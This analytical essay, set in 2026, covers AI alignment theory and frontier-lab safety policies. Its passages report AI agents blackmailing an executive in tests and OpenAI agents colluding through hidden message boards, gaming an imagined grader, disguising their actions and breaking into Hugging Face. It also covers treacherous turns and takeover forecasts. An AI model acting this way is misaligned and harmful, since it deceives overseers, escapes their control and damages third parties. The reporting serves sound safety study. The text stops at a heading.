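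Language models do not usually behave like the genie or the broom. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's writers should therefore conclude that alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want, is easier than they had thought. He says that MIRI expected it to be hard to build something that could tell good outcomes from bad ones reliably enough to serve as a machine's objective. GPT-4 could do this about as well as an ordinary person, and it gave its judgements openly, whereas a machine that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent. Critics often read his claim too broadly, but he does not say that MIRI expected machines to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

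Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble modelling reality. Soares recalled people saying that of course the machine could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett answered that MIRI had worried about both problems. He quoted Soares's 2016 paper, where Soares wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also read the essay behind the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" as describing a genie that cares very much about the objective it received but not at all about what its owner meant.

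Barnett's historical argument is the stronger one. A fable about a genie that misunderstands a wish is a poor warning about an AI that understands it perfectly. MIRI's side also admits that it did not expect such fluent language ability so early, and the broom example was a bad guide to the systems that came next. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "values". Barnett means what people say when asked, while Yudkowsky has often meant what people would want after much more thought and knowledge, which asking GPT-4 does not reveal.

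But the older reply looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2023. Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating in their instructions. In the July 2026 break-in described below, agents wrote that their planned actions were out of bounds and unethical, then carried them out anyway. However, one model in Vaid's experiments followed the rule every time, so a system that knows a rule can also follow it.

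In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes the more ambitious claim that a model's good behaviour generalises to new situations much as a person's does, and that this explains GPT-4's conduct more simply than a hidden indifference to morality. The 2025 experiments support the idea that training generalises broadly, but training on insecure code led to contempt for humans as readily as training on good examples led to good behaviour.

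Barnett's argument does not resolve one version of the specification problem. A judge that works well on ordinary cases may do badly when a powerful system searches for outputs that the judge will score highly. Reward hacking is a simple example. Developers can easily tell a model what they want, but they struggle to write an automatic test that rewards exactly that.

### Seeking power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable system would pursue access, resources and freedom from interference without anyone telling it to, because these help with almost any task. They did not think machines would crave power for its own sake.

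Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in invented office settings. In the best-known setting, a model handling a firm's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Explicit instructions against such conduct cut one model's rate to 37 per cent. The researchers had seen no such behaviour outside the laboratory.

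A year later something comparable happened outside a simulation. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, which asks agents to break into practice software through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files.

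They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the figure of 700. The trouble usually began with an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, which they had not planned. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. However, they assumed in their reasoning that a grader would read their logs and disqualify an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

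The agents organised projects to fool the grader they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. The first reports got the motive wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) said that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack.

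This is close to Omohundro's chess robot. To get a good mark, the agents obtained internet access, other people's credentials and control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. Their behaviour fits the prediction of self-preservation much less well. Agents near the end of their allowance volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but teach the others something, and some agents pressed them to volunteer. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, so they often had little to lose. At least one agent considered such an experiment but dropped it because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

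The agents may instead have gathered access because training had rewarded them for never giving up, an explanation that does not depend on Omohundro's argument about goals. About 95 per cent of the agents came from one research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release, and an OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI's technical report lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. The evidence is not enough to separate the two explanations.

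It is also unclear how far the behaviour would spread among ordinary agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore a selected group, and they were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues list themselves. They could not question the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under review. Commenters on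 the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argue that such a report should not be called independent. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the account of motives is less certain, and nobody outside OpenAI has established how the behaviour arose in training.

### Isolation

Early theorists spent much effort on "boxing", or confining a dangerous AI so that it could only talk, and few of them doubted that somebody would do this. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in text conversations and persuaded some of the people playing its guards to let it out.

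Companies instead connected their models to the internet and sold access to the public, for commercial reasons. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents finishing software tasks that would take people weeks, and they could do little of that work in isolation. When OpenAI did try to keep its agents apart in a test, the barrier failed without anyone persuading a human guard. The agents communicated through an internal service that they all used to install software and that had never been designed to prevent this. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not unplugged the machines. That is a fair question about this test, but unplugging them would not help with agents that customers want to use online.

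The OpenAI case is not isolated. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic has reported agents breaking out of restricted environments to cheat on tasks. Theorists were right that confinement would be hard, but they expected a highly intelligent AI trying to get past a wary human guard, whereas the failure at OpenAI was in ordinary infrastructure.

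### Warning before failure

Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad aims behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected, and turns on its makers only when they can no longer stop it. If machines behave this way, good behaviour in testing is very weak evidence that they are safe.

So far, AI systems have shown plenty of warning signs. By OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June one of them gained administrator control of the shared software service. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness that had given the agents control, moved to a fresh copy of the service and restarted its experiments on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical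 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. The staff had treated the earlier signs as a fault in one system and repaired that fault.

One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), doubts that the next warning will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra had expected to find a few agents escaping separately. Six months earlier, the typical documented case was a single agent tampering with a test. Cotra had also not expected the agents to try to falsify their own records, but about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions the agents had disguised. These attempts were small and fairly obvious, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated grader. A group that wanted to fool people could disguise its actions much better.

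Cotra judges the incident to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Readers asked how the rest would happen, and the answer depends on several steps nobody has observed, including companies handing more and more of their own work to compromised systems. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027 agents will probably be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation within their developer's systems, a part of the forecast that is easier to check.

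Anthropic's office experiment slightly supports Bostrom's worry. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't show whether the model was hiding anything, since it may simply treat fiction differently. Either way, tests would make the model look safer than it is, and most safety policies rely on tests to decide when a model is dangerous.

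### The pace of progress

Good's intelligence explosion has not happened, and a year ago the case against it looked strong. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) observed that in sixty years nobody had seen a system improve itself without help for more than a cycle or two. Performance had risen smoothly with computing power, and people had chosen the designs and paid for the machines. He also calculated that yearly research spending had grown from $52 billion to about $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

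The last comparison is weak, because MMLU scores cannot go above 100 and the best models were already near 90. Scores kept rising on tests with more room for improvement, sometimes in jumps. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 per cent to 24 per cent at the end of 2024. The best score was about 40 per cent a year later and 94 per cent by September 2026.

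*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts.

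| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
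| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers dismissed as extreme, forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion by September 2026. Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion, though overall progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario forecast.

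Other assessments rate the forecasters more favourably and the executives less so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and well off only on a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62 per cent and models reached 82. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as misses. All four had set dates that were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most attention-getting claims, so its one-in-five success rate is not representative.

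The two records mostly measure different things. Forecasters have generally underestimated how fast test scores and revenue would rise, while people who predicted rapid changes in whole professions have generally expected them too soon. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and economic growth have not appeared, as he and most other forecasters expected. The early theorists made both kinds of error. Good's forecast was decades too early, and MIRI's writers did not foresee that machines would master ordinary language before they could match people at science.

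Agents that can finish weeks of software work can also do part of the work of building their successors, so El Louadi's argument that people control every stage is weaker than it was in November 2025. None of this is an intelligence explosion, and abrupt change remains a forecast about more capable systems. Neither side can settle that forecast by pointing to smooth past trends.

### The critics' case

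The most common objection to the experiments is that researchers set traps for the models. Anthropic gave its model an opportunity for blackmail and few alternatives. Vaid's programming problems could not be passed honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid inserted the first cheat. The percentages therefore depend on the test design as much as on the model, and multiplying them by the number of AI users would not give a meaningful estimate.

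Such traps also occur by accident. Nobody meant to put impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and people often give each other impossible tasks. In one of Vaid's experiments, the team record started empty and 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, apparently because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The laboratory results are poor estimates of how often such failures happen in practice, but by the time Vaid published them, impossible tasks had already helped to cause a real failure at OpenAI.

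A subtler objection is that the models are copying their training data, which includes decades of fiction about treacherous machines and, more recently, safety researchers' own papers. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes MacDiarmid and colleagues conceding that data from earlier alignment papers influenced some of their results. A LessWrong reader noticed that in *The Terrarium*, a story on the same forum, agents use emotional language to press others that are nearly out of budget to sacrifice themselves, much as OpenAI's agents did.

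Copying would not make the intrusion at Hugging Face less harmful, but it would matter for the theory. Omohundro argued that any capable agent will tend to seek power, whatever it has read. If the tendency comes from the training text, developers can change it by changing the text or how the model interprets it, and there is some evidence that this works. Adding one line to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, largely stopped the cheating from spreading into other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from its training text that those who cheat also misbehave in other ways, and that the line broke this association. mbgsec objects that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt is not a fix. That seems too harsh a criticism of an experiment that identified a likely cause, but a reasonable warning to a company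 thinking of relying on the fix.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the theory's foundations. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk and found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that rest on consciousness, self-awareness or rivalry with humans. They want more attention to who owns the systems and how people use them. Their sample leaves out books and blogs, where much of the original theory appeared, and neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's depends on machines being conscious. But their advice would have helped OpenAI. Its agents' opportunity came from a shared service, a badly made benchmark and a decision to restart quickly, which a theory of superintelligence does not cover.

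Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly, and that people will keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They think the catastrophe the theorists feared would require someone to give great power to a system that had not proved itself on smaller tasks, and that firms have good reasons not to do this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. It also tells readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 that this was not a reason to accept the thesis. By the same standard, the mathematical results of 2026 are not a reason to reject it, because the thesis is more about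 how fast people adopt AI than how fast AI improves.

The economic record so far supports their view, as do the mundane causes of the break-in, most of which a good security team could fix. The evidence fits their account of how firms extend trust less well. OpenAI let a highly persistent research model run for days with a connection to its internal systems before anyone had established how it would behave in large numbers. A bank or hospital might well have moved more slowly, but the companies that build the most capable agents are also the first to use them, on their own code and computers, and have the strongest commercial reasons to hurry.

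## AI company safety policies after models neared their thresholds

Several AI companies had promised to hold back if their models became dangerous before they could make them safe. Anthropic was the first, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Language models were then essentially chat programs, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it rewrote the policy. The company was worried about dangers from models nobody had built yet, so it set conditions for acting later.

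### The promise

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay any model that can do X unless safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea in 2023. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest expertise make biological weapons. It required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

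Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards lagged, a commitment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

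OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's earlier policy, both tied safeguards to model capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 revision required safeguards before release for models at its "High" threshold, and during development too for models at "Critical". DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" and planned to test models often enough to get early warning before a model reached one. By 2025 both companies had also reserved some freedom to adjust if rivals did less.

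These schemes assumed that developers could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and that the evidence would convince rivals and officials as well as the developer's own staff. They also assumed that governments would then act, and that one company could bear the consequences of stopping until they did. Government action mattered because Anthropic already expected some later safeguards to be beyond any single company's ability.

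### The biology threshold

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. The company reports that it built better classifiers because of the policy than it otherwise would have, at a reasonable cost.

Karnofsky argues persuasively that a written requirement gave the same goal to the many teams whose work is needed to make a model hard to trick. These teams have other priorities, and include the engineers who keep the service fast, the staff who hear from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and the partners who sell the model on their own platforms. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

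Anthropic also narrowed the requirement just as it took effect. That same month, it changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been.

Anthropic took the step without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a written test does not show that someone could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company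 still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its "High" biology safeguards to a new agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent needed them.

Anthropic had already reported problems with its first RSP in October 2024. The policy called for a safety margin between the model Anthropic had tested and the next one that might be dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict that margin with its techniques, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish it. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that it would not rush them.

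Taking precautions against an uncertain danger is sensible inside a company, where a few executives can make that decision, but it does little to persuade competitors or legislators, who will want to know whether the danger is real. Anthropic concluded that the thresholds had done little to build the consensus it had hoped for, though it saw "some of this effect".

Governments have done more than Anthropic's complaint about slow action suggests. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks like the RSP, and the idea shaped California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require large developers to write a safety framework and publish at least a description of it. Signatories to the EU code are also supposed to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But developers largely decide for themselves what is acceptable,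 and none of these rules specifies a danger at which every developer must stop.

### What version 3 replaced

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It gave three reasons: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. To illustrate the last, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

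The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections, but protecting weights from theft by states, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, and it now begins from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

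In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risk, and must explain why the company went ahead. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether Claude might sabotage the company's work.

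The rewrite also removed a threshold when Anthropic was close to being unable to rule out that a model had crossed it. Under version 2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It removed the threshold two weeks later, though it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each new top model and had published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

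| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception if rivals do less; tests every six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; Roadmap and Risk Reports; a single AI research threshold |
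| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed in July and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

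Anthropic activated ASL-3 while unsure whether it was needed, and about nine months later it stopped using thresholds as triggers for a pause. Almost every correction in the history of nuclear doctrine took longer. But this one made things easier for the company, and nuclear planners were also quick to accept corrections that demanded little of them.

### The argument over the broken promise

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old commitments distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered a pause, possibly for years, because nobody knew how to meet the security requirements sooner. Staff therefore had a strong reason to find that the threshold was still some way off. This gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models' capabilities, much as the US Air Force once had a reason to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles.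 Karnofsky thinks the company can be more honest in a Risk Report if a frank answer does not commit it to drastic action.

He also thinks targets work best when they are hard but achievable, as the ones for blocking misuse turned out to be. Anthropic had set its higher targets at whatever level would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could reach them. He expects that pausing alone in today's politics would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise it.

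Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and actually do so, keep the promise but use its exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the third option. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was untrue. But they objected that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They warned that other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. They also criticized Anthropic for not making binding promises that would have demanded little of it, such as minimum staffing for safety work, and for still setting its own goals and grading its own progress.

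Anthropic could also have written the new policy and kept it in reserve until the old one required a pause. Karnofsky concedes that this would not have been obviously wrong, but argues that safety teams have to know now whether to work towards achievable goals or impossible ones. That is a good reason to change the goals, but a weaker reason to give up the promise before any model had triggered it.

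For critics, the main issue is trust. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs a website that hosts much of the AI safety debate. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound them "to a mast". When someone complained in an earlier exchange that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that they would not move. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and by this spring it stood near zero.

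Mowshowitz and Habryka both accept that dropping the old policy was right, given Anthropic's goals. They object that the company gained years of goodwill and recruited people with a promise it could rewrite whenever it liked. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company always called the RSP a living document and that the exception made every commitment conditional.

The critics have the better case here. The exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was crossing a threshold without such safeguards. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), justifies removing the promise by describing a race in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, but says this "has not yet arisen". So the company removed the promise without having used the exception, because it expected to need the exception later. Like massive retaliation,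 the promise was easiest to make when the difficulty of keeping it was still years away.

### The AI research threshold

Only one research threshold remained after the rewrite, the one Anthropic reached first. It concerns AI systems that speed up the development of better AI systems. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it finds that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

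Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard. If a company in an ordinary year uses three times as much computing power and becomes three times as efficient at using it, its effective scale grows ninefold, and two such years multiply it by 81. Progress has doubled in speed if the company achieves that 81-fold growth in a single year. This is hard to judge because the comparison is with the pace Anthropic would have achieved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

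In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's staff then examined a private version of the company's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article co-written with an AI system, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Any plausible error in the estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the figures could not show whether the models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders are not much better placed to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence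 METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its stock market flotation papers. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true. Declaring early is also prudent, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic had admitted in the same filings that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But the public cannot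 see the forecasts on which the decision now rests.

The condition in Anthropic's policy was therefore met less than nine months after the company had removed the strongest commitment attached to it. People generally understood the old policy to mean that at this level the company would protect its model weights from hostile states or stop. Under the new policy, it will pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. These measures are substantive, and several would have been useful at any level, but none of them requires the company to wait.

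### The November statement and the delay

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The flotation raised more than $81 billion. The statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

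"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended at length, but it fits the insider footnote and the November filing better. The list of names is impressive, but the signatories agree on little else. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster progress. Some have also worked for or founded rival companies. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of people with widely differing views, but it does not settle what a safe AI company would do.

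On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

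The rise suggests that a company can afford a short delay, but it is a poor test of the fourth assumption. Six weeks is much less than the years Karnofsky feared, and the price may have risen because of rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, and the delay does not yet meet that condition.

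In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down, and for laws that would make everyone do so. He proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A waiting period is easier to check than the old promise because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days.

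### Counting operations instead

Legislators also found it hard to recognise a dangerous model, and mostly relied on something easier to measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

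Computing power is attractive as a trigger for several reasons. A developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. A leading chip of 2023 could do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. That much computing is expensive, so the trigger doesn't affect small companies and universities. For years, models trained with more computing power had also reliably been more capable.

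EU negotiators settled on the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. If efficiency triples every year, the rate in Anthropic's example, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in late 2023 would take one twenty-seventh as many, about 3.7 × 10²³, in late 2026. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models but miss more of these efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

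Training compute also leaves out much of what now makes a system dangerous. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer, or train a small model on the output of a large one using little compute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because hundreds of them worked together, but their training compute would have been the same if they had worked alone. American war planners similarly measured bomb damage by blast, which they could calculate, and neglected fire.

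The EU's choice is easier to defend than the war planners' was, because the law allows for the threshold being wrong. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it or change the threshold. Crossing it also has modest consequences, since testing a harmless model wastes some money, whereas pausing one for a year might bankrupt a company. A crude threshold is good enough for deciding which models to examine, but Anthropic had wanted one precise enough to decide when to stop.

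## How to stress-test an AI risk framework

A framework such as a company safety policy can fail because an assumption it depends on is false. The history of nuclear, cyber and space doctrine suggests ways to find such assumptions early. Whether to use them for AI depends partly on how much the history of nuclear weapons can teach us about it.

### Does the comparison hold?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice on AI. The main objections to the analogy are that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is built by private companies, changes quickly, and consists largely of software that outsiders can't easily detect or count. People also don't share a view of AI's danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies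 and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that many AI systems are easy to copy once someone has paid to develop them, so a norm against spreading them would come under more pressure than the norm against spreading nuclear weapons.

Hatz replies that most of the 43 works use the nuclear analogy in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others learn from failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same response, whether or not computer chips resemble uranium.

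Copying a policy or an institution requires a close likeness between the two cases. The usual proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) shows that AI inspectors would lack the kind of instruments that arms inspectors have used. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Researchers can partly examine how an AI model works inside, but not well enough to settle an argument among experts.

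Hatz's sample leans towards the analogy's supporters, because it only includes works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and several of the harshest critics wrote in magazines. Still, Hatz is right to distinguish learning from a history from copying its policies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies arms control to AI, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". A method for finding errors can carry over to AI because AI experts also wrote theories before they had much evidence, and their organisations also have reasons to resist correction.

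Two of the objections do make the method harder to apply. Eisenhower could order photographs of missile sites, but the best evidence about AI belongs to companies that may be harmed by releasing it. It was also ordinary for a correction to nuclear doctrine to take seven years, and a correction that slow would come many model generations too late for AI.

### Six steps

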